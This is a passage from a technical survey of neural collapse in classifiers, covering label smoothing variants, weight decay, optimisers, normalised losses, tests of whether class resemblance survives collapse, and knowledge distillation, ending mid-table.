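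On images with artificial corruption such as noise and blur, MaxSup had a calibration error of 0.145, against 0.158 for smoothing and 0.260 for hard targets, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives different figures, but they also favour MaxSup. All three had error rates of about 36%.

The MaxSup and label smoothing penalties differ only on examples the network gets wrong. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the two losses are the same and have the same collapsed optimum. MaxSup should therefore matter most early in training and on large datasets such as ImageNet, where training errors persist.

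### Targets that keep class relations

Smoothed targets make every wrong class equally wrong. Several methods instead give more probability to classes that resemble the correct one.

*Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) keeps 1 − α on the correct class and learns during training how to divide α among the others. Each class has its own list of K − 1 probabilities, which start out equal and apply to all training images of that class.

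Chhabra and colleagues train this list of probabilities using cross-entropy with the roles of target and prediction reversed. Ordinary cross-entropy is linear in the target, so minimising it would put all of α on whichever wrong class the network already finds most probable. Under the reversed loss, the best list is proportional to the network's average predicted probabilities for the wrong classes. The network still learns from ordinary cross-entropy, with the list held fixed. On CIFAR-100, this method reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 78.3% when both losses updated both the network and the list.

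The learned lists look sensible. On CIFAR-10, for example, the list for dogs gives the most probability to cats. Suppose the target for a car is 0.9 for car, 0.08 for truck and 0.01 each for bird and frog. Dividing the remaining 0.1 equally would make the car logit lead every other logit by 3.3. With the unequal target, it should lead the truck logit by 2.4 and the bird logit by 4.5, so the car and truck clusters end up closer together. Chhabra and colleagues confirmed this pattern on Fashion-MNIST by measuring cosine distances between class means, which were nearly equal with ordinary smoothing and uneven with their method. The clusters still tighten because all images of a class share one target. Even a car that looks unusually like a truck has the same target as any other car.

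The target vector for cars can also give trucks a different share than the target vector for trucks gives cars, and then templates and class means may not line up. Massion and colleagues prove that, for squared loss and equal class sizes, the templates match the class means after some rotation or reflection and a change of scale, whatever the target vectors. So poor alignment under such targets doesn't mean that training has failed.

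Chhabra and colleagues report large gains on CIFAR-100, such as 81.1% accuracy with ResNet-50 against 78.8% for label smoothing, but the baseline figures appear to come from earlier papers. On the six image datasets where they ran the baselines themselves, their method beat label smoothing by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Liang and Davis (2023) instead build the relations into the templates, which they fix before training with angles that depend on how close the classes are in a hierarchy. They add a loss that draws the activations towards the templates. For car, truck, cat and dog, we could put the two templates within each pair at 90 degrees and templates from different pairs at 120 degrees. The four vectors still add up to zero, as in a regular simplex, where every angle would be 109.5 degrees. Liang and Davis report less severe mistakes at about the same accuracy.

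Severity here means how far up the hierarchy we must go to find a group that contains both the predicted and the correct class. Average severity can mislead because extra mild mistakes lower it. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) examined targets that spread probability according to a hierarchy. As these targets followed the hierarchy more closely, average severity fell mostly because the networks made many more mild mistakes, while severe ones stayed about as common. If a classifier makes 50 mistakes of severity 1 and 50 of severity 3, the average is 2. Another 50 mistakes of severity 1 would lower it to 1.67, even though the classifier would be worse.

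This trade-off isn't inevitable. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) adds a classifier for each level of the hierarchy and trains the classifiers to agree. It reports less severe mistakes with no loss of accuracy on three large datasets. Comparisons of such methods should report the number of mistakes at each severity as well as the average severity.

### Weight decay

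In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, the five-layer MNIST network took about 380 passes to reach a trace ratio of 0.01 with a weight decay of 0.00001, and just under 300 with 0.00005 or 0.0001. With 0.0005, the ratio never reached 0.01 and levelled off near 0.03 in all three runs. This limit on weight decay is specific to that setup, which used the Adam optimiser. A ResNet-20 in the same study collapsed with a weight decay of 0.001 under stochastic gradient descent, and Guo and colleagues saw strong collapse at 0.0005.

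Widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 units also cut the time to collapse from 383 passes to 257. Networks with ReLU units reached a ratio of 0.01, while those with SiLU, a smoother alternative, levelled off just above 0.05.

Weight decay on the biases should rarely matter. In the squared-loss analysis by Massion and colleagues, the class means stop forming a simplex only when the bias penalty exceeds s/(1 − s). For s = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.0101, roughly 20 times a typical weight decay of 0.0005.

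### Optimisers

Zhao and colleagues found that the way an optimiser applies weight decay can matter more than its strength. Adam rescales weight decay together with the gradient, while AdamW applies it separately. On Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet9 ended with a within-class variation of 0.04 when trained with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. Across all their runs, AdamW networks stayed further from alignment, even with much stronger weight decay.

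The sum of the templates helps explain this. For each training example, the slopes p_k − q_k add up to zero over the classes, so the gradients for the K templates do too. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the sum of the templates therefore changes only through weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the sum is multiplied by 0.99995 at each step and halves about every 13,900 steps, or 30 passes through 60,000 images in batches of 128.

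Momentum of 0.9 makes this about ten times faster if weight decay is part of the gradient, because momentum accumulates the decay over successive steps. It doesn't help if weight decay is applied as a separate step. This matches the results on Fashion-MNIST, where NC0, the measure of that sum, ended at 0.0002 with decay in the gradient and at 0.55 with decay as a separate step. Zhao and colleagues also found that two runs with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 reached nearly the same training loss but quite different degrees of collapse.

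With adaptive optimisers, the updates to the templates no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues analyse the simplest case, where the optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient entry and the activations are fixed at a regular simplex. In each coordinate, the update then raises one template and lowers the other K − 1 by the same amount, so with more than two classes the updates don't sum to zero. With decoupled weight decay, the templates then settle at values that don't sum to zero either.

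In this example, the leftover sum doesn't change the predictions, because it adds the same vector to every template and therefore the same amount to every logit. With ten classes, the misalignment measure is 0.8, even though the templates line up perfectly with the class means once we subtract the average template. This may partly explain why accuracy hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues moved from AdamW to Adam. It also suggests measuring alignment in AdamW networks both before and after subtracting the average template. The extra vector can't explain looser clusters, however, since the within-class measure doesn't use the templates.

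### Losses that build in the simplex

Another approach removes vector lengths from the problem. NormFace, an earlier method, scales activations and templates to length 1, drops the biases and divides the cosines by a temperature before the softmax. Koromilas and colleagues propose two variants. In the first, NTCE, the softmax compares the correct template with every activation in the batch, instead of one activation with every template. With ten classes and a batch of 1,024 images, each comparison covers 1,024 vectors instead of ten. However, the loss then pushes a template away from other activations of its own class, so the second variant, NONL, leaves those activations out of the denominator.

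| Loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | Squared distance within classes, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1% | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| NormFace | 72.4% | 76.4% | 0.06 |
| NTCE | 72.9% | 76.7% | 0.05 |
| NONL | 73.6% | 76.5% | 0.06 |

Most of the tightening comes from normalisation, since NormFace produces clusters about as tight as those from the two new losses. Koromilas and colleagues also report that their losses matched cross-entropy's final values on four of five collapse measures in under 7.5% of the training steps cross-entropy took. One of their measures, the effective rank within classes, can mislead because it counts how many directions the spread covers and ignores how large the spread is. A tiny round cluster therefore scores worse than a long thin one.

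The benefit was larger with unequal class sizes. When the rarest CIFAR-10 class had a hundredth as many images as the most common one, accuracy was 70.2% with cross-entropy, 76.3% with NONL and 77.3% with NTCE. The main drawback of both losses is that they need large batches, because small ones don't contain enough examples of other classes. They also add a temperature to tune. A simpler method that fixes the templates as a simplex in advance gave about the same ImageNet accuracy as cross-entropy, 75.4%, but its activations were less useful for new tasks.

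### Noisy labels

Wrong labels in the training data also affect the clusters. Suppose we replace a fraction η of the labels with labels drawn at random from all K classes. Averaged over many similar images, the target becomes 1 − η + η/K for the true class and η/K for every other class, which is a smoothed target with α = η. A network that learned only this average would end with a finite lead and tight clusters. A large network can instead memorise the wrong labels by moving the activation of each mislabelled image into the cluster of its wrong class.

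Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2023), in *Memorization-Dilation*, measured how this affects test images. They trained networks with nine wide hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets, with label noise from 2.5% to 40%. They measured memorisation as the average distance between the activations of mislabelled training images and the test mean of their true class. Test clusters became looser as memorisation increased, roughly linearly at low and moderate levels.

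Memorisation and test-cluster spread had the same relationship under hard and smoothed targets. At equal label noise, the smoothed networks memorised less, had tighter test clusters and were more accurate, except at the lowest noise levels on CIFAR-10. This is probably because smoothing limits how far a wrong label can move an activation. With two classes and α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the labelled class's logit is 2.9 above the other, whereas with hard targets the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

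### Comparing the settings

| Setting | Effect on clusters | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training with hard targets | Slowly tighter | Usually a small gain in accuracy | Computing time, and growing confidence in mistakes |
| Smoothing, α around 0.05 to 0.1 | Tighter and more even, with shorter activations | 0.2 to 1.7 points on ImageNet, and usually better calibration | Confidence is less useful for finding mistakes, and the outputs can teach a second network less |
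| Temperature scaling after hard targets | None | Lowest calibration error in all six comparisons | Needs held-out data and leaves accuracy unchanged |
| MaxSup | Looser than smoothing, with classes further apart | 0.4 to 0.8 points over smoothing on ImageNet | No difference from smoothing once training errors are gone |
| Label Smoothing++ | Tight, with similar classes closer together | 0.2 to 1.2 points over smoothing in matched image tests | An extra K × K table to train |
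| Hierarchy-aware templates | Similar classes closer together by design | Less severe mistakes | Needs a hierarchy, and average severity can mislead |
| More weight decay | Faster tightening, up to a limit | Helps to bring about the simplex | Too much stalls collapse or training |
| AdamW instead of Adam | Usually looser, with poorer template alignment | Accuracy about the same | Template-based measures are harder to read |
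| Normalised losses | Closest to a regular simplex | About 1 point on ImageNet, and more with rare classes | Large batches and a temperature to tune |
| Noisy labels | Looser on test images | None | Lower accuracy, which smoothing partly offsets |

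## Testing what the clusters still say about class resemblance

A network can lose information about which classes resemble each other when its clusters become tighter and more evenly spaced. Resemblance can mean two things here, and each needs its own test.

Class resemblance can be between whole classes or between a single image and another class. In a ten-class photograph network, the mean activation of the dogs may be closer to the mean of the cats than to the mean of the trucks. Within the dog class, the activation of a dog with pointed ears and a short muzzle may lie slightly towards the cats, while another dog's lies slightly towards the horses.

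A network can have either kind without the other. For example, Label Smoothing++ keeps similar classes close together but gives every image of a class the same target. Conversely, if half of the dogs lean towards the cats and half lean equally far towards the trucks, the dog mean is equally far from both, although each dog's activation shows which of the two it resembles.

Class-level resemblance takes one number per pair of classes, or 45 for ten classes. Example-level resemblance takes K − 1 numbers per image, or 450,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so a network can lose far more of it.

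### What exact collapse would leave

In exact collapse, every activation equals its class mean, and the cosine between any two centred means is −1/(K − 1). With ten classes, the cosine is −0.11 both for dogs and cats and for dogs and trucks. Neither the positions of activations within a class nor the angles between class means then show which classes resemble each other.

We can measure the lost information with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. If h depends only on the class, it can carry at most log K nats of information about the input. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.30 nats, while identifying one of the 50,000 training images takes 10.82. The logits are a function of h, so they can't carry more than h does.

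A network that is only close to collapse may keep much more information, because even small differences between examples can carry it. Suppose a network separates two labels along a line, with centres at −5 and 5. Each label covers two hidden groups, whose centres lie 0.1 on either side of the label's centre, and the examples in each group vary around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance within a label is 0.0104 and the variance between labels is 25, so the trace ratio is about 0.0004, which most people would call collapsed. But the two groups are ten standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them sorts almost every example into the correct group. Measures of tightness therefore can't establish what information the clusters still contain.

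### Evidence for loss

Müller and colleagues estimated how much information about individual images remains in the logits. For each of 300 airplane and 300 dog images from the CIFAR-10 training set, they computed the airplane logit minus the dog logit. Random crops and flips change the image on each pass through the network, so this number varies a little from pass to pass. If the numbers for two dogs differ by much more than this variation, the two dogs can be told apart by their logits.

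The estimate is

average over images x of [log g(y − μ_x) − log(average over all images x′ of g(y − μ_x′))]

with g(u) = e^(−u²/2σ²). Here y is the logit difference for one random version of image x, μ_x is the average over five random versions, and σ² is the average squared deviation from those averages. The printed formula uses the same index for both averages. Read literally, that would keep the estimate from ever exceeding zero, so code should keep x and x′ apart.

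The estimate can range from 0 to log 600, or 6.40. It equals log 2, or 0.69, if all the images collapse to two points, one per class. Müller and colleagues computed it every 4,000 training steps. The estimate was very small at first, rose quickly and then fell slowly, especially in the network with smoothed targets. Late in training it stayed slightly above log 2.

The approximations behind the estimate limit what we can conclude from it. It compares the spread between images with the spread from cropping, σ. If the logit differences within each class are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the estimate is roughly log 2 + ½ log(1 + s²/σ²), which is 1.04 when s equals σ and 3.00 when s is ten times σ. Training on cropped images also shrinks σ, so a cluster can become much tighter without changing the estimate if s and σ shrink in proportion.

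With only five samples per image, the averages μ_x also contain noise that looks like a difference between images. If the code reuses one of the five samples as y, the estimate is about 0.80 even when all the images of a class have the same true average. A value slightly above log 2 is therefore compatible with complete loss of information in this logit difference.

The comparison between hard and smoothed targets is more reliable than either value alone, because the approximations affect both networks. It agrees with the poodle picture, in which smoothing left little trace of how much a given poodle resembles a tench. But a single logit difference can show how airplane-like a dog is, but not whether the dog looks more like a cat or a horse. It also leaves out everything in h that the final linear layer ignores.

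For whole classes, the evidence is a Fashion-MNIST comparison by Chhabra and colleagues. With hard targets, the means of similar kinds of clothing were closer together, while smoothing made the distances between class means nearly equal. The network was a small LeNet with a test accuracy of about 82%, so the hard-target version may have been far from collapse. The comparison shows that smoothing removes the uneven spacing within an ordinary training run, but longer training with hard targets might remove it too.

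### Evidence for survival

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether differences between classes survive collapse when the training labels hide them. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until it made no training errors. By the standard measures, its activations were collapsing into five clusters arranged in a regular simplex. Exact collapse would have put all airplane and dog images at the same point.

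The two original classes in each merged pair remained distinct. Yang and colleagues computed the average squared distance between the activations of each pair of original classes. Early in training, each original class drew together on its own, and the two classes in a merged pair approached each other only later. At the end of training, the activations of two dog images were still closer on average than those of a dog image and an airplane image. In t-SNE plots of a single merged cluster, the two original classes formed separate islands, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

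To measure how much was left, they took the following steps:

1. Collect the activations of all the training images with the same merged label and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Split them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact groups without using labels.
3. Use the ten resulting groups as new training labels, and train a linear probe, a new linear classifier, on the frozen activations.
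4. Match the groups to the ten original classes in the way that gives the highest accuracy, and test the probe on the original test images.

The probe scored above 93% on the ten-class test set, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the network had kept only the merged labels, the probe would have to guess between two classes and would score about 50%. Picking the best matching adds very little to the score, because there are only 32 options and the test set has 10,000 images.

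The training loss doesn't reward this separation. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss on detailed labels into the loss on merged labels plus a term for confusion within a merged label. Suppose dog and airplane share a merged label, and a network with all ten outputs gives a dog image a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for airplane. The full loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.5. The loss on the merged label is −log 0.9, or about 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 comes from confusion between dog and airplane. Training on merged labels lowers only the first part. The structure that Yang and colleagues found must therefore come from the images and from the way the network learns.

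The merged classes also have to look different to stay separate. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 official groups of five similar classes, and Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 using those groups as labels. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the two-wheelers. When they merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups instead, the original classes were much easier to separate.

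*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) offers a reason. It proves, for a simplified model of images, that a network trained on coarse labels ends up almost unable to detect the features of subclasses. In that model, every image of a class contains a common feature, and each subclass feature appears in only a fraction of the images, so the network learns the common feature and largely ignores the rest. Crabs and lobsters fit this description. Airplanes and dogs share no obvious feature, so a network probably has to learn to detect both in order to give them the same label. The 93% result is therefore strong evidence that visually different groups survive within a label, but much weaker evidence that fine resemblances do.

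The architecture matters as well. DenseNet-121 gave results like those of ResNet-18, but VGG-18's features clustered only by the merged labels, even early in training. Yang and colleagues had no explanation for this. The strength of the structure also varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

They also prove that the structure arises in a network with one hidden layer, trained on four clusters of synthetic data with two labels. After training, examples from the same cluster are much closer together than examples from different clusters with the same label. The proof covers training only while the network's outputs are still small, so it explains how the structure starts but doesn't show whether it lasts.

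Yang and colleagues tested resemblance between classes more directly with a reverse experiment, in which they randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, making 20 in all. The two halves of the dog class are as alike as two classes can be, but a simplex would put them as far apart as dogs and trucks. Early in training the activations formed ten clusters, and by the end they had moved towards 20. The two halves of each class still lay closer to each other than to other classes, but by a smaller margin than earlier in training.

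### Resemblance that appears early and fades

Later studies found the same sequence in other settings. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) compared the distances between ImageNet classes in activation space with their distances in WordNet, a graph of word meanings in which "bulldog" sits under "dog". The correlation rose quickly during the first five passes through the data, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined.

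Networks also learned broad groups before narrow ones. Malashin and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the right group. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on this task after 6 passes. It took 64 passes with three random groups of the same sizes. This control is needed because telling three groups apart is easier than telling 1,000 classes apart, whatever the groups contain.

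Malashin and colleagues computed the correlation of 0.6 after placing the activations in ten dimensions with UMAP, because plain distances showed no clear trend. Like t-SNE, UMAP adjusts distances to the local density of points, so the correlation reflects which classes lie closer together but not how much closer they are.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, followed the rise and fall in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They built artificial languages in which they knew exactly which inputs resembled each other. In the simplest, each input consists of a unique ID number, a colour such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The label is one of eight combinations, such as red circle. Each combination is a separate class, so the targets contain no link between a red circle and a red square.

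The test measured the similarity of every pair among the 800 inputs as the dot product of their activations. These similarities were then correlated with two reference tables. One table gave the number of attributes that two inputs share (0, 1 or 2), and the other gave only whether their labels match. The correlation with shared attributes rose close to 1 in some models, around pass 30 for the largest, and had declined by pass 10,000. The correlation with the label table kept rising. The largest models showed both phases most clearly, so the early structure didn't arise because the last hidden layer was too small.

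A fully collapsed network would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the attribute table, because inputs with the same label share both attributes. This value follows from the proportions in the data, where an eighth of all pairs share both attributes, half share one, and three eighths share none. The measure's useful range is therefore 0.71 to 1. To address this, the study repeats the comparison using only pairs with different labels, and the correlation still rises and falls.

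A simplified model in the same paper shows where the early structure comes from. Each input's activation is the sum of one vector per word, scaled to length 1. All red inputs share the vector for red, so a training step on a red circle also moves the red squares. For fixed simplex templates, the paper derives how the activations change in the first step. With many examples per label, its formula gives these cosines between the change for red circles and the changes for other labels:

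| Other label | Shared attribute | Cosine after the first step | Cosine in a simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Colour | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Blue circle | Shape | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Blue square | None | −0.71 | −0.14 |

Colour counts for more than shape because four labels share each colour and only two share each shape. The model's best solution is nevertheless an exact simplex, which is possible because the network can use the vector of each unique ID number to move one input without moving any other. Without the scaling to length 1, the attribute structure remains until the end of training.

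The other two languages are closer to natural language, and more structure survives in them. In one, the last word of a sentence depends on the categories of its subject and verb, and some categories are much more common than others. Some similarity between different labels remained after 10,000 passes, though the unequal frequencies may account for it. In the other, the last word depends on a word that the model can find only by following nested brackets. In this language, the grouping by category peaked later and was still faintly visible at the end. Models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept the most structure.

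These experiments used toy settings. Each model saw the same inputs thousands of times and made one prediction per input, whereas language models usually see most of their text only once. The experiments show that resemblance can arise without help from the labels and that enough capacity and training time can remove most of it, but not that a network of practical size loses that much.

### What could reconcile the results

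The results disagree partly because the experiments test different things. The merged-label experiments test whether a network keeps groups apart inside one label, where the loss exerts no pressure either way. The experiments with artificial languages test resemblance between labels, which the loss and weight decay affect directly because unequal distances between class means produce unequal logits. So a network can lose the resemblance between dogs and cats and still keep apart two kinds of dog that share a label.

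**Training length** probably matters less than it seems from the number of passes. The first artificial language used all 800 inputs in every step, so 10,000 passes were 10,000 updates, while 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 make about 390,000. The effect of each update matters more than the count. With five classes, the slope of the hard-target loss is only about 0.0002 when the correct class's logit leads by 10, and Yang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate on a standard schedule, so the late updates change little. Smoothed targets keep pulling stray activations back, so they should remove structure sooner, at least in the directions that affect the logits.

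The study of optimisers by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that longer training alone isn't enough. When they extended training on Fashion-MNIST from 200 to 2,000 passes, the clusters in networks trained with AdamW became tighter and more symmetrical at some values of weight decay, but the alignment of templates and means hardly changed.

The inputs also differ. An ID number unique to one example lets the network set that example's activation vector almost freely, as the unconstrained features model assumes. Photographs have no such ID, so a network must use features shared between images, and the activations of similar images tend to move together. This may explain why the structure fades so thoroughly in the simplest language but persists in image networks.

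**Where the information lies** could explain why the logit measurements and the probes disagree. With five merged labels, 508 of the 512 dimensions in a ResNet-18's last hidden layer are unread directions. A network could separate dogs from airplanes in those directions while its logits showed only the merged label. Müller and colleagues measured only logits, and Yang and colleagues probed the whole activation vector, so both could be right about the same network. Weight decay should eventually shrink spread in the unread directions. It had no effect on the separation of hidden groups in Yang and colleagues' synthetic experiments, but those runs lasted only 1,000 steps.

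Training may not end in a regular simplex, since deep networks can favour arrangements with fewer dimensions, as *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) also notes. The class means can then be unequally far apart even at the optimum. These unequal distances don't necessarily reflect resemblance, because the targets treat all classes symmetrically and so give no reason for dogs to be closer to cats than to any other class.

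### How to test a network

Start by computing the standard measures of collapse on the training images, then collect activations for training and test images. Save them as 32-bit numbers. In 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 5 are 0.004 apart, which could erase the kind of structure we are looking for. Next, split every activation into the part that affects the logits and the part that doesn't. With one template per row of `W` and one activation per row of `H`, this takes four lines:

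```
D = (W[1:] - W[0]).T
Q, _ = np.linalg.qr(D)
read = H @ Q @ Q.T
unread = H - read
```

This works only if there are at most d classes, because with more, the templates usually leave no unread directions. The tests below apply to the whole activation and to each part.

**Comparing similarity matrices** tests resemblance between whole classes.

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of class means, measured from their common average.
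2. Choose a reference that doesn't come from the network, such as distances in WordNet or human ratings of similarity.
3. Correlate the two sets of numbers over all pairs of different classes.
4. Shuffle the class names in the reference 1,000 times and repeat the correlation each time, to see how high it gets by chance.
5. Split the images of each class into two halves and compute the cosines from each half. If the two patterns disagree, the pattern is mostly noise.

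The correlation should always be reported with the range of the cosines, because it can stay the same while the differences between them shrink. With the classes cat, dog, car and truck, for example, the cosine early in training might be −0.20 between the two animals and between the two vehicles, and −0.40 between an animal and a vehicle. Later in training, the two values might be −0.330 and −0.335. The correlation with a reference that groups the animals together and the vehicles together is exactly 1 both times, although the difference between the two values has shrunk to a fortieth of its earlier size.

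**A linear probe with controls** tests whether the activations contain a property that wasn't in the training labels. For example, we can merge some classes, train the network on the merged labels, and then train a probe to recover the original classes. We standardise each coordinate first, because a penalty on the probe's weights makes small differences hard to detect. We measure accuracy on images that neither the network nor the probe has seen, because in 512 dimensions a linear classifier can usually separate 513 points into two groups however we label them. It could therefore fit random labels for the 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class.

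Two controls help to interpret the probe's accuracy. Running the same probe on a network with random weights shows how much of the property is easy to read from the images without training the network. The probe can also be run on the logits. If it is as accurate there as on the whole activation, the information is also available from the network's outputs alone.

**Clustering before probing**, the approach Yang and colleagues take, is a stricter test than a linear probe. The probe looks for a direction that separates the known groups, even if they differ only slightly along it. Clustering finds the groups only if they account for much of the variation left in the class. K-means always returns as many groups as we specify, so we need to compare them with the hidden labels before drawing conclusions. Running k-means directly on the activations, without t-SNE, is a useful check that the groups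 don't depend on the projection. When the hidden labels are available, we can also compute the ratio that Yang and colleagues use, which divides the average squared distance between different hidden classes with the same label by the average squared distance within one hidden class. A ratio near 1 means no hidden structure. In the earlier example with centres at −5 and 5, the ratio is 51, even though the trace ratio is only 0.0004.

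**Comparing two networks** tests resemblance for single images. For each image, subtract the average logits of its class from its own logits, and find the wrong class whose logit is highest after the subtraction. Without the subtraction, the answer would be "cat" for almost every dog, which is class-level resemblance. Then do the same in a second network trained from different random weights, and count how often the two networks pick the same class. With ten classes, random picks would agree about 11% of the time. Shuffling the images within each class gives the right chance level if some classes come up more often than others. Agreement well above chance means that the logits still show which class a particular image resembles. (Training a student on the outputs is another way to find out whether they contain such information.)

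| Result | What we can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Class cosines match the reference better than shuffled names do | The class means reflect resemblance | Whether the differences are large enough to matter |
| Cosines are equal within the noise between the two halves | The class means don't show resemblance | Whether single images do |
| The probe beats its controls | The activations contain the property | Whether the predictions depend on it |
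| The probe works on the unread part but not on the logits | A new classifier on the activations could use the property | Whether longer training would remove it |
| Clustering recovers the hidden classes | They account for much of the variation left inside a label | Whether similar classes would also survive |
| The probe does no better than chance | No linear trace is detectable with this amount of data | Whether a nonlinear or weaker trace exists |
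| Two networks agree on the nearest wrong class | The logits show resemblance for single images | Whether people would judge the images the same way |

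## Training a second network from the first one's outputs

Distillation trains a student network to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. The aim is usually to get a small student to perform almost as well as a large teacher. Distillation also tests how much information a collapsed classifier's outputs still contain, because the student learns about the teacher only through those outputs.

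### Temperature and small probabilities

The standard form of the method comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). In the paper's example, a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The teacher's outputs reflect this difference, which a hard target omits, but the probabilities are so small that they barely affect the loss. For one handwritten 2, a network might give the digit 3 a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the digit 7 a probability of 10⁻⁹, while for another 2 it might be the other way around.

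Temperature scaling with a T above 1 makes these differences large enough to affect training. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) explains that if we have only the teacher's probabilities, we can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. At T = 4, the two small probabilities become about 0.032 and 0.006 times the correct class's probability.

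The student's loss usually has two parts:

loss = (1 − β) · cross-entropy with the true label + β · T² · cross-entropy with the teacher's outputs

The teacher and student both use temperature T in the second part of the loss. After training, the student goes back to T = 1. The gradients of the second part shrink roughly as 1/T², so multiplying that part by T² keeps the two parts balanced when T changes.

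At a high temperature, the gradient of the loss with respect to each student logit is approximately proportional to its difference from the teacher's logit, if we first subtract the mean from each network's logits. Distillation then approximately minimizes the squared error between the two networks' logits, with every class weighted equally. At a low temperature, classes with very low logits have little effect on the loss, which can help a small student that can't copy everything. In Hinton and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at all temperatures above 8, but students with 30 units did best between 2.5 and 4.

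In another test, the student's training images included no 3s. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the bias for that class was raised by an amount chosen using the test set. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits.

### What a collapsed teacher passes on

Suppose a teacher has four classes: dog, cat, horse and truck. The first two rows of the table show an uncollapsed teacher's outputs for a dog that looks a little like a cat and for one that looks a little like a horse. The third row shows the outputs of a fully collapsed teacher, which gives every dog the same logits.

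| Image | Logits | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-like dog | 8, 4, 2, 0 | 0.979, 0.018, 0.002, 0.0003 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.13, 0.08 |
| Horse-like dog | 8, 2, 4, 0 | 0.979, 0.002, 0.018, 0.0003 | 0.58, 0.13, 0.21, 0.08 |
| Any dog, collapsed teacher | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.993, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.60, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 |

With the uncollapsed teacher, raising the temperature makes the difference between the two dogs visible. With the collapsed teacher there is no difference to reveal. Its output is exactly a smoothed target. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best lead m, with m divided by T, gives its strength:

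α = K / (e^(m/T) + K − 1)

Here α is 0.01 at T = 1 and 0.53 at T = 4. If the student uses the same temperature as the teacher, the logits that minimize its loss also have a lead of 6, at any T. The student could therefore have learned the same thing from smoothed labels, without a teacher.

Real teachers fall between these cases. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with label smoothing (α = 0.1) on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and measured the average entropy of its outputs. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable. At T = 1 it was 0.888, compared with 0.851 for an exact smoothed target. At T = 2 it was 4.55, compared with 4.83 for a fully collapsed teacher. The outputs were therefore close to smoothed labels but still contained some structure.

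### Does smoothing spoil a teacher?

Müller and colleagues noticed the problem on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with hard targets and dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. The second student misclassified 17 more images out of 10,000 than the first, and its teacher was also trained without dropout, so this experiment alone is weak evidence against smoothing.

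In their second, better experiment, Müller and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into the smaller AlexNet on CIFAR-10, ignoring the true labels (β = 1) and repeating each setting five times. With teachers trained on hard targets, they used temperatures from 1 to 16, and all the students did better than an AlexNet trained directly with smoothed labels. Teachers trained with smoothing, used at T = 1, were more accurate than the hard-target teachers, but their students were no better than that AlexNet and sometimes worse. Müller and colleagues concluded that smoothing erases the information that makes distillation useful, and their mutual-information estimate supported this.

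Shen and colleagues disagreed. They argued that a student doesn't need the resemblance that smoothing erases between very different classes, such as poodles and tench, and that the wider gap between similar classes should make the hard distinctions easier to learn. They distilled at T = 1 without true labels. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student reached 71.8% accuracy with a ResNet-50 teacher trained on smoothed labels and 71.4% with one trained on hard targets. For a ResNet-50 student, the figures were 77.1% and 76.3%. On the bird dataset, smoothing the teacher's labels raised both students' accuracy by more than a point.

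For ResNet-50, label smoothing lowered their measure of within-class variance in the predicted probabilities only from 0.322 to 0.311, and longer training with CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, reduced it more. But their printed code computes only the spread of the correct class's probability. In the example above, that spread would be zero for the uncollapsed teacher's two dogs, even though their wrong-class probabilities differ. The measure therefore can't show whether the useful information survives.

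### Drift towards similar classes

Chandrasegaran and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results by varying the temperature. They used a ResNet-50 teacher and β = 1 throughout. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and student | Teacher's targets | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Hard | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
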